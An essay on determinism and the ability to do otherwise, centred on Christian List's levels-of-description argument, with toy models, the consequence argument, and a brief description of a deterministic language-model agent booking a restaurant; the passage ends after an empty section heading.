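# Alternative Possibilities at the Level of the Agent: Determinism, the Ability to Do Otherwise, and Language-Model Agents

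## What does determinism rule out?

In the philosophy of free will, alternative possibilities are the courses of action open to a person when she acts. A diner hesitates between the soup and the salad, then orders the soup. Most people would say that she could have ordered the salad. But suppose that physics is deterministic, so that the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that she would order the soup. Many philosophers think that she then plainly could not have ordered the salad. Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that she still could have, because what is possible for a person depends on a less detailed description of the world than the physical one.

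Determinism is the thesis that the history of the world up to any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows exactly one continuation. Peter van Inwagen defines it more strictly in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975). On his definition, for every instant some true proposition expresses the complete physical state of the world, and any one of these propositions, together with the laws of physics, logically entails all the others. The description of a state at one time may not contain information about other times, such as the information that Jones will raise his hand ten seconds later. Otherwise, anyone could make determinism true by definition by including the future in the description of the present.

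Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the diner's order, since the laws might be beyond our knowledge. It also differs from fatalism. If her meal were fated, it would arrive whatever she decided, but in a deterministic world her deliberation is among the causes of her getting the soup. Whether our own world is deterministic remains an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes the claim that quantum physics has refuted determinism as controversial. The dispute about free will can proceed without an answer, because it concerns what would follow if determinism were true.

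Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist in a deterministic world, and compatibilists hold that it can. Neither side has to take a position on whether determinism is true. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism concludes that nobody has free will. In this debate, a libertarian is an incompatibilist who is confident that we have free will and infers that determinism is false.

The basic argument for incompatibilism is short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives it in roughly this form:

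1. Anyone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise than she actually does.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will.

The argument draws on a picture of time as a set of forking paths, with one past, several futures branching from it, and a person standing at the fork. In a deterministic world the paths do not fork. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a compatibilist has to reject one of them. Premise 2 goes further than the definition of determinism, because it concerns what a person can do and the definition concerns only how the whole physical world can continue. List's case for compatibilism rests on denying that the possible continuations of the physical world settle what a person can do.

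### The consequence argument

The best-known defence of premise 2 is the consequence argument, which runs as follows. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So whatever follows from them, including our actions, is not up to us either.

Carl Ginet published a version in 1966, and van Inwagen's versions became the standard ones. His 1975 paper works through a single case. A judge can stop an execution by raising his right hand at a certain time, T. After calm deliberation, and with no pressure, drugs or hypnosis at work on him, he keeps his hand down and the criminal dies. Could he have raised it? Van Inwagen writes P0 for the state of the world at some time before the judge's birth, L for all the laws of physics joined together, and P for the actual state of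 the world at T. He then reasons, in effect, as follows:

1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. Whoever can make P false can also make false anything that entails P. Given determinism, then, the judge could have made the conjunction of P0 and L false.
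5. P0 concerns only a time before his birth, so he could have falsified the conjunction only by falsifying L.
6. Nobody can falsify a law of physics.
7. So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

Van Inwagen traces the incompatibility to step 6, which he supports by imagining a world where nothing ever travels faster than light. A physicist there could build an accelerator that would push protons past that speed, but never does because of the cost. In that world, "nothing travels faster than light" would be true but not a law, because the physicist could produce an exception. Likewise, a proposition that someone could make false just by raising a hand is not a law. David Lewis and other compatibilists dispute the sense in which step 6 is true, but they accept that nobody can break a law of nature.

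In a later book, *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen isolated the step that carries "not up to us" from the past and the laws to our actions. Let Np mean that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Let H describe the state of the world in the distant past. The argument assumes NH and NL, the fixity of the past and the fixity of the laws, and then applies a rule that van Inwagen named Beta:

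From Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Suppose no one has any choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on earth ends if it does. Then, by Beta, no one has any choice about whether life on earth ends. If determinism is true, H and L together entail P, so it is a logical necessity that if H, then if L, then P. No one has a choice about logical necessities. Applying Beta once with NH gives N(L → P), and applying it again with NL gives NP. P can be any truth, including that the diner ordered the soup.

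McKay and Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta in this form is invalid. Their example is a fair coin that nobody tosses, though someone could have. No one has a choice about the coin's not landing heads, because a toss would not have ensured heads, and for the same reason no one has a choice about its not landing tails. Beta then implies that no one has a choice about its landing neither way. That is false, since someone could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the meaning of N. In one formulation of the repair, Np means that no one can do anything such that, if she did it, p might be false. The coin is then no longer a counterexample, because it might land heads if someone tossed it. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that van Inwagen's revised argument, unlike the original, is logically valid. A compatibilist therefore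 gains little from the flaw in Beta and does better to examine the premises or the word "can".

### Three readings of "could have done otherwise"

On the conditional reading, which goes back to David Hume and which G. E. Moore defended in 1912, "she could have ordered the salad" means that if she had tried (or chosen) to order it, she would have succeeded. Determinism does not rule this out. Although she was never going to ask for the salad, the kitchen had it and the waiter would have taken her order.

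The dispositional reading is a newer, related view. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe it as the view that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she has a disposition to do it when she tries. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Determinism does not make the glass any less fragile, and defenders of this reading say that it does not remove unused abilities either.

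On the modal reading, the diner could have ordered the salad only if it was possible for her to order it with everything else as it was. What would have happened under other conditions doesn't matter. Determinism seems to threaten the ability to do otherwise most on this reading, because if "everything else" includes the complete state of the physical world, she could only have ordered the soup.

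Many philosophers nevertheless find the conditional and dispositional readings too weak. List imagines an agent with an obsession so deep that she is psychologically incapable of ever trying any action but one. By any ordinary standard she cannot do otherwise, yet it may well be true that she would succeed if she tried something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice of two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted the blond puppy, she would have picked it up, because she would not have had the condition. So on the conditional reading she was able to pick up the blond puppy, although in fact she was not.

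A pianist who usually plays a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes under the pressure of an audition is a difficult case for the dispositional reading. He keeps the disposition to play it well, but there is little he can do to play better in that room. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) distinguishes global abilities, which a person has across circumstances in general, from local abilities, which a person has in particular circumstances, and argues that the free will debate concerns local ability. The fact that the pianist plays well at home does not show that he could have played better at the audition.

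List adds a logical test, adapted from Keith Lehrer. If two phrases mean the same thing, swapping one for the other should not change which conclusions follow. Suppose that an agent does not try to do X, and that if she does not try to do X, she cannot do it. It follows that she cannot do X, but not that she would fail if she tried, or that she lacks the disposition to succeed when she tries. So "she can do X" does not mean that she would succeed if she tried, or that she has the disposition to succeed when she tries.

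Van Inwagen had already argued that the conditional reading would not rescue the compatibilist even if it were allowed. If we substitute it for every "could" in the argument about the judge and all the premises are still true, the conclusion stands. If a premise comes out false, van Inwagen counts this as evidence against the reading, because he has argued for each premise separately. It is fair for him to challenge the compatibilist to find the mistake in his argument for that premise, though the compatibilist may feel that he is treating both outcomes as support for his view.

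Defenders of the conditional reading have since strengthened it. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* considers only situations in which the agent keeps her "personality frame", meaning her character, skills, settled values and any phobias, while her passing desires vary. On this version, Danielle is unable to pick up the blond puppy and the diner is able to order the salad, which answers the counterexamples. But it does this by specifying what has to stay the same when we ask what someone could have done, which the modal reading leaves open in the phrase "everything else as it was". Much of the disagreement about free will and determinism is about how much that phrase should cover.

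Some compatibilists avoid the difficulty by denying that freedom requires alternatives. They follow Frankfurt (1969), whose *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will force him, by threats, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain, if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do it, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible although he could not have done otherwise. A common reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out, is that Jones could at least have shown the sign that would have triggered the intervention. Frankfurt's claim is also about moral responsibility, so a reader could accept it and still want to know whether determinism takes away people's alternatives. List still requires alternatives for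 freedom because he finds a freedom that never includes the ability to do otherwise "watered-down". He does not accept Martin Luther's "here I stand; I can do no other" as a counterexample. On List's interpretation, Luther could not recant without betraying his values, but recanting was not strictly impossible for him.

### Levels of description

Anyone who keeps the requirement and adopts the modal reading, as List does, has to find a compatibilist answer in the notion of possibility itself. List finds it in the relation between levels of description. Temperature is a familiar example. A complete physical description of a litre of air would give the position and velocity of each of its more than ten thousand billion billion molecules, while a thermometer shows a single number. In a simple gas such as helium, that number depends only on the average energy of the atoms' motion.

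Temperature *supervenes* on the motion of atoms, which means that there can be no difference in temperature without some difference in the motion. Two flasks of helium whose atoms move in exactly the same way must have the same temperature. But atoms can move differently and still produce the same temperature. If two atoms at opposite ends of a flask exchanged velocities, the average kinetic energy would not change, and neither would the temperature. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* when many different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state. Describing the gas by its temperature is a form of coarse-graining, because it treats an enormous number of detailed states as one. The coarse description is as true as the detailed one, and it is more useful for judging whether the flask will burn your hand.

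List holds that beliefs, goals and visible circumstances are related to the physical world as temperature is related to atoms. The diner's state of mind cannot change without some physical change, but her hunger, her knowledge of the menu and her mild preference for something warm could all be the same even if a few ions in her brain were in slightly different places.

A computer program can be deterministic by design. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next *token*, which may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The program selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The selection often involves a random draw, but the random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, its seed. When the model's full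 computational state, including any seed, fixes the next token, the model has *token-level determinism*. A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to memory and tools, so that its outputs become actions. If the model produces a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, for instance by searching the web or sending a message, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. An agent whose model has token-level determinism might compare two restaurants and book a table at one of them, while the computational state fixes each token it produces.

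## How can physical determinism leave more than one action possible?

To get from the definition of determinism, which concerns the physical world, to the premise that nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise, the incompatibilist has to rely on what List calls the *linking assumption*:

*If only one future sequence of events is physically possible, then only one course of action is possible for the agent.*

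List argues that even if physics allows only one future, in which a diner orders the soup, ordering the salad could still be possible for her, because physical possibility and possibility for an agent depend on different descriptions of the world. An event is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws and the complete physical history so far. On his account, an action is possible for the agent if it is consistent with her *agential state*, which is the state of the agent and her surroundings as a theory of human agency describes it. Many physical states can realise the same agential state, and although each has only one future, those futures may differ.

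List argues separately that we should rely on a theory of agency to determine what people can do. His formal model shows that, if so, the linking assumption can be false.

### Histories and what they leave open

The model treats the world as a system that is in some state at each time. S is the set of states the system could be in, and T is the set of times, ordered from earlier to later. A *history*, h, assigns a state h(t) to every time t, so it completely describes one way the world could go. The laws of physics exclude most histories, and the ones they allow make up the set Ω.

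Let hₜ be the part of h up to and including time t. Determinism is then a condition on Ω:

*For any histories h and h′ in Ω and any time t, if hₜ = h′ₜ, then h = h′.*

In a deterministic world, histories that agree up to a time t agree throughout, whereas in an indeterministic world at least two histories agree up to some time and then diverge.

List defines possibility with a standard device from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. At time t, a history h′ is *accessible* from h if and only if h′ agrees with h up to t. "It is possible that p" is true in h at t if and only if p is true in at least one history accessible from h at t, and "it is necessary that p" is true if and only if p is true in all of them. In a deterministic world, the only history accessible from h is h itself. On the model so far, "it is possible that she orders the salad" and "it is possible that she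 does not" can therefore never both be true, as the incompatibilist claims.

A function σ (sigma) maps each physical state s to the agential state σ(s) that it realises. Each physical state realises only one agential state, so the agential state cannot vary unless the physical state does (supervenience). Many physical states can realise the same agential state (multiple realizability). Applying σ to a physical history at every moment gives an agential history, which records what the agent believed, wanted and faced, without the physical detail. Doing this for every history in Ω gives σ(Ω), the set of possible agential histories.

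The definitions of determinism, accessibility and possibility apply to σ(Ω) as they did to Ω. An action is *agentially possible* for someone at t if she performs it in some agential history that agrees with her actual one up to t. Every agential history in σ(Ω) comes from at least one history that physics allows, so floating up to the ceiling is not agentially possible for the diner.

Suppose two physical histories differ before noon only in ways that σ ignores, such as the positions of a few ions in the diner's brain. They therefore produce the same agential history until noon, when she orders soup in one and salad in the other. That shared agential history has two possible continuations, although each physical history has only one. Two actions are therefore agentially possible even though only one future is physically possible, so the linking assumption fails.

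### Ten digits

This is easier to check in a system small enough to write out in full. Its state is a single digit from 0 to 9. If the current digit is n, the next is the last digit of 3n + 1, so 8 gives 25 and is followed by 5. The coarse description has only two states, Low for 0 to 4 and High for 5 to 9.

| Digit now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
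| Next digit | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Group now | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | High | High | High | High |
| Next group | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | High | High | Low | High | High |

The digits are deterministic by List's definition. Because every digit has exactly one predecessor, they also meet van Inwagen's stricter definition, on which the state at any time fixes the past as well as the future. Ω contains ten histories, one for each starting digit. Those that start at 0, 1, 3 or 4 cycle through 0, 1, 4, 3 for ever, and those that start at 5, 6, 8 or 9 cycle through 5, 6, 9, 8. Those that start at 2 or 7 alternate between these two digits.

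Someone who could see only the groups would see just four coarse histories, two of which begin with Low. Starting at 0, 1, 3 or 4 produces Low forever, and starting at 2 produces Low, High, Low, High and so on. Starting at 5, 6, 8 or 9 produces High forever, and starting at 7 produces High, Low, High, Low and so on.

Suppose the system starts at 0. The next digit must be 1, so at the level of digits High cannot come next. But the coarse history so far is just "Low", and of the two histories that begin with Low, one continues with High and the other with Low. So at the coarse level, either High or Low can come next.

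We can read this as a very crude model of a diner. The group at time 1 is her state of mind as she hesitates, and the group at time 2 is her order, with Low for the soup and High for the salad. Five physical states realise the hesitation. Four of them lead to the soup and one, the digit 2, leads to the salad. She is in state 0, so physics guarantees the soup, but her state of mind alone does not rule out the salad.

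At time 2 this openness is gone. If a history begins Low, Low, the next state must be Low. The only digit that leads from Low to High is 2, and a history with 2 at time 2 must have had 7 at time 1, so it would have begun with High.

Whether the coarse level branches depends on how we group the digits. If we keep the same rule and the same ten histories but sort the digits into Even and Odd, the branching disappears. Tripling a number and adding one turns even into odd and odd into even, so the two groups always alternate and the coarse level is as deterministic as the digits. Even and Odd is as coarse a grouping as Low and High, so coarseness by itself does not create alternatives.

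The number of fine states also matters. Ten starting digits can produce at most ten coarse histories, so the branching must eventually stop. Each time a coarse history forks, the fine histories compatible with it divide between the branches. Five were compatible with Low, and only four with Low, Low. This is why List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, say that indeterminism can emerge for a suitable σ and a "sufficiently large" Ω. For a person to face a hundred two-way choices, with every combination of them open at the outset, there must be at least 2¹⁰⁰ physical histories, or about 10³⁰. That is not a serious obstacle for a human being, since the molecules in even a litre of air can be arranged in vastly more ways.

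The third factor is how much of the coarse history we hold fixed. In his initial sketch of the argument, List says that an agential state is consistent with every sequence of events that at least one of its physical realisations supports, which takes only the present state into account. His formal definition is more demanding because it holds fixed the whole agential history up to the present. In the digits example, the two formulations give different results at time 2. The state Low alone can always be followed by High, because 2 is among its realisations, but the history Low, Low cannot be followed by High. If the sequence had no first moment, the coarse past would always determine the coarse future.

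The stricter definition protects List against the objection that he finds alternatives by ignoring the past, but it also allows fewer alternatives. A physical state that would lead the diner to order the salad counts only if it is compatible with her entire agential history, including every meal she has enjoyed and every resolution she has made about salad.

### When determinism carries over

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2011), the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield gives a general account of when determinism carries over from one level to another. He starts from a set of micro-states, a rule that takes each one to its successor, and a division of the micro-states into groups, which he treats as macro-states. The two levels *mesh* if the rule always takes a whole group to a single group. They mesh when the groups are Even and Odd, but not when the groups are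 Low and High, because the rule takes four members of Low to Low and the fifth to High. When the levels don't mesh, a deterministic rule for the micro-states produces indeterminism among the macro-states.

Butterfield considers two ways to restore determinism by redrawing the groups, and both have drawbacks. The first is to merge the groups that the rule mixes up. With Low and High, this leaves a single group of all ten digits, and the coarse description is then deterministic only because it no longer distinguishes between any of the digits. The second is to split the groups that the rule breaks up. Dividing Low into {0, 1, 3, 4} and {2}, and High into {5, 6, 8, 9} and {7}, makes the coarse level deterministic in one step, but Butterfield points out that in general the rule may break up the new, smaller groups in turn.

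Similarly, we could always restore determinism in the diner's case by adding a variable to our description of her psychology that separates the brain states that lead to soup from those that lead to salad. That variable might correspond to a faint memory of a disappointing salad, in which case it belongs in her agential state and the salad was never open to her. Or it might have no more psychological meaning than "the digit is 2" has for someone who sees only Low and High. List needs at least some cases of the second kind.

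Butterfield also gives real examples from physics. The equations for fluid flow and diffusion are largely deterministic macro-level laws that mesh with the motion of the molecules, at least approximately and for most initial states. Meshing fails in the pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them deterministically. If we describe the system by its quantum state alone, without the positions, its evolution becomes indeterministic, with the ordinary probabilities of quantum mechanics. Butterfield sees nothing mysterious in this. Determinism can also arise from randomness at a lower level. Random collisions send a grain of pollen in water along an unpredictable path, but the probability of finding it in any given region changes over time according to a deterministic equation. As List told Musser (2015) in *Scientific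 American*, determinism at one level is "fully compatible with indeterminism, both at higher levels and at lower levels".

List came across Butterfield's paper while finishing his own and regards it as independent support for the claim that lower-level determinism can coexist with higher-level indeterminism. Butterfield recommends List's manuscript for a full defence of the compatibilist use of this idea. Their agreement is good evidence for the mathematics, which is not really in dispute, but weaker evidence for the philosophy, since Butterfield says only that a compatibilist can take this sort of indeterminism to be what free will involves.

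Butterfield also mentions that a failure to mesh can be unwelcome. Jerry Fodor, whose work List cites in support of treating mental states as distinct from their physical realisations, held that sciences such as psychology have their own laws. David Papineau objected that Fodor had assumed without argument that the levels mesh. If they do not, people with the same psychology may do different things, and exceptionless psychological laws will be hard to find. List can accept this because he thinks psychology and the social sciences mostly discover what makes an action more or less probable. But he cannot hold both that the diner's future is open and that a strict psychological law determines what she will order.

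### Where the probabilities come from

The branching in the digit system soon stops, but List and Pivato describe a deterministic system in which it never does. Its state is any number between 0 and 1. The rule doubles the number if it is at most ½, and otherwise doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 1/7, the system goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, then back to 2/7, and repeats from there. If we label the numbers up to ½ A and the rest B, the coarse history that begins at 1/7 is A, A, B, B, A, B and so on.

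Every possible sequence of As and Bs is the coarse history of some starting number, so however long a sequence has run, either A or B can come next. Finer groupings still leave more than one possible next step. With four groups, each a quarter of the line, a number in the first quarter can go to either the first or the second quarter. List and Pivato explain this by the system's sensitivity to small differences. Two starting numbers that are very close together typically move twice as far apart at each step, so they eventually fall into different groups.

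List and Pivato also assign probabilities to these possibilities by measuring how much of the line leads to each outcome. If the sequence begins with A, the starting number is between 0 and ½. Numbers up to ¼ lead to A next, and those above ¼ lead to B. Each outcome takes up half of the available numbers, so each has probability ½. Likewise, the eight possible sequences of three letters correspond to eight stretches of the line of equal length, so each has probability ⅛. At the coarse level of description, the deterministic rule therefore produces sequences with the same probabilities as repeated tosses of a fair coin.

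This calculation assumes that stretches of equal length are equally probable, which does not follow from the rule or the grouping. List and Pivato acknowledge that many other probability assignments would fit the same coarse histories, but they prefer this one because it treats A and B alike. The digit system also needs an added assumption about probability. If all ten starting digits are equally probable, the probability that High follows an initial Low is 1/5. If 2 is twice as probable as each of the other digits, that probability is 1/3. The grouping shows that both outcomes are possible, but their probabilities depend on weights that must be added to the fine states.

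Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, works in much the same way. It can start from molecules that move deterministically, as in Newton's physics. Physicists then assign probabilities to all the arrangements of molecules that fit a gas's temperature and pressure, and calculate how the gas is likely to behave. List and Pivato give an example in which the best description changes twice as the scale increases. When someone pours a few drops of blue dye into a tank of water, the collisions of the water molecules may be deterministic. Under a microscope, each dye particle appears to wander at random, and a probabilistic model describes it best. To the naked eye, the colour spreads smoothly and predictably, and a deterministic equation describes that.

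These probabilities could be real features of the world or only measures of our ignorance of the details. List and Pivato call the first kind objective chance and the second epistemic probability, and they claim that we can tell them apart at every level of description. They ask whether the probability would change if we knew the complete history up to now *at that level*. Before a gambler throws two dice, the probability of a double one is 1/36, and it would stay 1/36 even if we knew everything about the previous throws and the gambler's habits. After the throw, with the dice hidden behind a screen, we would still say 1/36, but the complete history would now include the result, and knowing it would change the probability to 0 or 1. They therefore count the probability before the throw as objective chance and the probability after it as epistemic.

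The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1, because anyone who knew the past and the laws completely would be certain of the outcome. List and Pivato accept this as long as the past, the laws and the chances all belong to the same level. They reject asking how the chance of a coarse event, such as rolling a double one, changes given the exact positions of the molecules. They call this a category mistake, because coarse probabilities are defined only for coarse events.

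The reply is less decisive than it looks. Every coarse event corresponds to a set of fine ones, as "the group is High" corresponds to "the digit is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9". So we can mathematically combine both kinds of event in one calculation, and the probability of High after the digit 0 is then zero. The ban on mixing levels is a philosophical proposal about what chance is, and Schaffer's side can reject it. List and Pivato also say that their critic would be unable to distinguish the dice before the throw from the dice behind the screen. I think the critic could, by saying that a look behind the screen would remove our ignorance about the thrown dice, while only molecular detail would remove our ignorance about the dice before the throw.

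List's argument about free will does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because the linking assumption is about possibility, and the coarse level can branch whether or not the branches have objective chances.

### Kenny's earlier version

The idea that determinism at one level leaves freedom intact at another is older than these models. List names Anthony Kenny as an important precursor. In *Determinism and Mind*, one of his Gifford lectures, Kenny distinguishes psychological determinism, which holds that laws about mental states fix what we do, from physiological determinism, which holds that laws about the nervous system do. He thinks that saying someone acted voluntarily rules out psychological determinism but not physiological determinism, even if the laws of the nervous system turn out to allow no exceptions.

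He defends this against an objection he finds in John Lucas and Elizabeth Anscombe. According to the objection, our actions are mostly bodily movements, so if processes beyond our control determine the movements, they determine the actions too. Kenny replies that being able to do something under one description doesn't imply being able to do it under another. He can usually hit a dartboard. If he happens to hit it in the exact centre, then hitting the board and hitting the centre are the same event on that occasion, but it doesn't follow that he can hit the centre.

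List objects that Kenny never worked out precisely how possibility at one level relates to possibility at the other, and that he drifts towards the conditional and dispositional readings of "can". In *Freewill and Responsibility* (1978), for example, Kenny explains having the opportunity to strangle a kitten partly in terms of whether he could do it if he wanted to. The function σ supplies the missing relation, using the modal reading of "can".

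But Kenny's reason for not using ordinary modal logic also applies to List's model. In standard systems, whatever is actually the case is possible, and the same is true in List's model because every history is accessible from itself. Kenny says that he can never remember how to spell "seize", so he tosses a coin to decide the order of the vowels. Sometimes he gets it right. On those occasions it was possible, in List's sense, that he would spell the word correctly, yet he still can't spell it.

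List mentions a repair that David Storrs-Fox suggested to him, on which a person is able to do something if and only if it is agentially possible for her to do it and she would succeed if she tried. This handles Kenny's spelling case, since trying would not guarantee success. It also gives the right result for Danielle, who would succeed in picking up the blond puppy if she tried but whose psychology rules out her trying. List sets the repair aside for simplicity and says his argument works with or without it.

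### What the model proves

List calls his model a "possibility proof". It shows that three claims are consistent: the physical world is deterministic, agential states supervene on physical states, and more than one action is sometimes agentially possible. The linking assumption is supposed to hold for every deterministic world, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, provided that "possible for the agent" means agentially possible.

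List and Pivato prove that *any* indeterministic system can emerge from a deterministic one. Given any set of branching histories, we can construct a more detailed world that consists of a book and a clock. The book contains one complete history, past and future, and never changes, while the clock shows the time. This world is deterministic, but someone who sees only the current entry in the book sees a history that can branch, because other possible books contain the same entries up to now and different ones afterwards. List and Pivato don't suggest that any real system works like this, but their construction shows that we can't learn which higher-level histories branch in our world from the mere possibility of a deterministic basis.

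Whether human psychology branches is therefore a further question, and partly an empirical one. Our agential states might resemble either Low and High or Even and Odd. List accepts that we would lack free will in his sense if psychology turned out to be deterministic. He thinks this is unlikely, because genes, upbringing, education and social background explain only part of the variation in how people behave. That is weak evidence for branching, since we would also expect unexplained variation if psychology were deterministic and researchers had measured only some of the relevant beliefs, desires and memories.

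The model also leaves open whether agential possibility is the kind of possibility that freedom requires. The digits have no beliefs or goals, and nobody thinks that the system is free at time 1 because High could come next. The same is true of the dice and the dye. The difference in the diner's case must come from the theory of agency that describes her as choosing between soup and salad. An incompatibilist who asks whether the diner could have ordered the salad can accept every definition and every step of the proof and still insist that her question was about the diner's whole situation, including the ions.

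## Why should theories of agency decide what an agent can do?

List needs a reason to leave the ions in the diner's brain out of an account of what she could have done, and he offers one in what he calls his "top-down" argument. Set out as numbered premises, it runs:

1. Our best guide to what exists in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain.
2. Mental states supervene on physical states, but nobody can realistically reduce psychology to physics, and nobody can explain human behaviour without psychology.
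3. Theories of human behaviour, from folk psychology to decision theory, explain what people do by attributing to them sets of several possible actions.
4. So we have good reason to believe that people really do have several possible actions.

We believe in electrons because physicists cannot do without them, and List thinks we should believe in options because theories of agency cannot do without them. These theories include folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, and decision theory, the mathematical study of how someone with given beliefs and preferences chooses among options. List takes his opening premise from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Arthur Fine and calls it the "naturalistic ontological attitude". *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* compares the free-will sceptic to someone who denies that unemployment exists because quantum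 mechanics does not mention it.

In *Mechanical Choices* (2022), a reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore's book of the same name, List adds a condition. We should believe in whatever our explanations require, provided it is consistent with the rest of science. The formal model meets that condition by showing that agential histories can branch even if physics is deterministic. Our belief in options is still provisional, like our belief in electrons, and we would lose the support for it if a better theory explained behaviour without options.

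Some incompatibilists will say that the condition has not been met. Graham (2020), reviewing List's book *Why Free Will Is Real*, admires the book but complains that it never discusses van Inwagen's consequence argument, most contemporary incompatibilists' main reason for their view. If that argument is sound, determinism rules out alternative possibilities, however useful they may be to economists. List replies in a separate paper that the argument mixes levels of description. Graham finds this proposal interesting but "far from obviously correct".

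### What explanations of behaviour need

In List's simplest example, he asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross, and both times he arrives. A physical account of what the two journeys have in common would have to cover the drivers' brains, their bodies and the cars, and might be impossible to give in practice. An intentional description, which explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and choices, needs only one sentence: each driver understood where he wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

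This supports the reality of beliefs and goals, but not yet of alternatives. A driver with only one possible action could still understand the request and act on it. For alternatives, List argues that whenever we explain why someone kept an appointment or voted for a populist party, we assume that she had options, processed them in some way, quickly or slowly, and then made a choice that her state of mind more or less supports. If she could not have stayed away from the appointment, there would be no choice to explain. Economists draw this as a decision tree, in which each fork is a choice and each branch is an option. A theory may predict that a person will follow one path, but the other branches remain part of the theory.

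List also points out that adding or removing an option can change what people choose even if nobody picks that option. Suppose the diner scores each dish by how much she would enjoy it, but takes 2 points off the cheapest dish on the menu because she dislikes looking stingy. She orders the dish with the highest total.

| Dish | Price | Enjoyment | Total if the menu has no bread | Total if the menu has bread |
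|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | £3 | 2 | – | 0 |
| Soup | £5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Salad | £7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When there is no bread on the menu, soup is the cheapest dish and she orders the salad. When bread is added, soup is no longer the cheapest, so she can order it without embarrassment, and she does. She never orders the bread, but we have to mention it to explain why she switched. List thinks such effects are hard to understand unless the agent could have chosen the unchosen option in at least "a thin, technical sense".

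Not every theory of choice predicts this effect. If the value of each dish didn't depend on what else was on the menu, adding a dish she would never order would make no difference. But unchosen options can matter even to people with these ordinary preferences when more than one person is involved. Suppose Ann must offer Ben part of £10 and wants to keep as much as possible. If Ben can only accept, she will offer him as little as she can. If he can also refuse, leaving them both with nothing, and would do so if he felt insulted, she will offer more. Ben accepts the larger offer, which Ann made because he could and would have refused an insulting one.

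### The judge's question

List finds further support in the ordinary meaning of "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argues in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977) that "can" always carries a qualification of the form "in view of X", which speakers usually leave unstated. We can get from London to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus, in view of the transport available. In view of our bank balance, perhaps we can take only the bus. "A can do B in view of X" is true if and only if A's doing B is logically consistent with the constraints that X picks out. The more constraints X includes, the fewer things A can do.

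"Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" therefore has several readings. List thinks we normally mean that he could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world up to the act. List sees no reason for the meaning to change when scientists use the sentence.

Kratzer makes a similar point with a story. A judge asks himself whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A lecturer, Professor Schielrecht, says the question makes no sense because, given the whole situation of the crime, including all the murderer's dispositions, the man could not have done anything else. Kratzer replies that the professor has misunderstood the question. The judge left the qualification unstated, and the professor supplied "given the whole situation", but the judge probably meant "given such and such aspects of the situation". Understood that way,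 the question makes sense and its answer is not trivial.

List quotes this story but suggests "psycho-physical processes" where Kratzer's professor holds fixed the murderer's "dispositions", and the best agential description where Kratzer's judge has in mind "such and such aspects". These changes matter because a violent temper is both a disposition and part of a person's agential state. Kratzer's judge may well be setting the temper aside and asking what a man with normal self-control could have done. List's formal definition does not allow this, because it holds fixed the whole agential history, including the temper. The phrase "in view of his capacities as an agent" also holds less fixed than List's definition does, since Brutus's agential history includes his fear of Caesar's ambition and his commitment to the other conspirators, but his capacities do not. Ordinary usage is good evidence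 that people ignore physical details such as ions when they ask what someone could have done, but weaker evidence that they hold fixed everything List does.

Kratzer's semantics also does not settle which X matters for freedom. An incompatibilist can accept it and say that freedom depends on what Brutus could do in view of the complete physical past, which is a meaningful question. Whether the incompatibilist and List would then be using "can" in different senses is a separate dispute. In the philosophy of language, *Agentive Modals* criticises the analysis of ability as consistency with constraints. It proposes that "John can swim across the river" means that there is some action such that, if John tries to do it, he swims across the river. On this view Kenny, with his coin, does not count as able to spell "seize" merely because a correct spelling is consistent with the facts.

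### Options as the starting point

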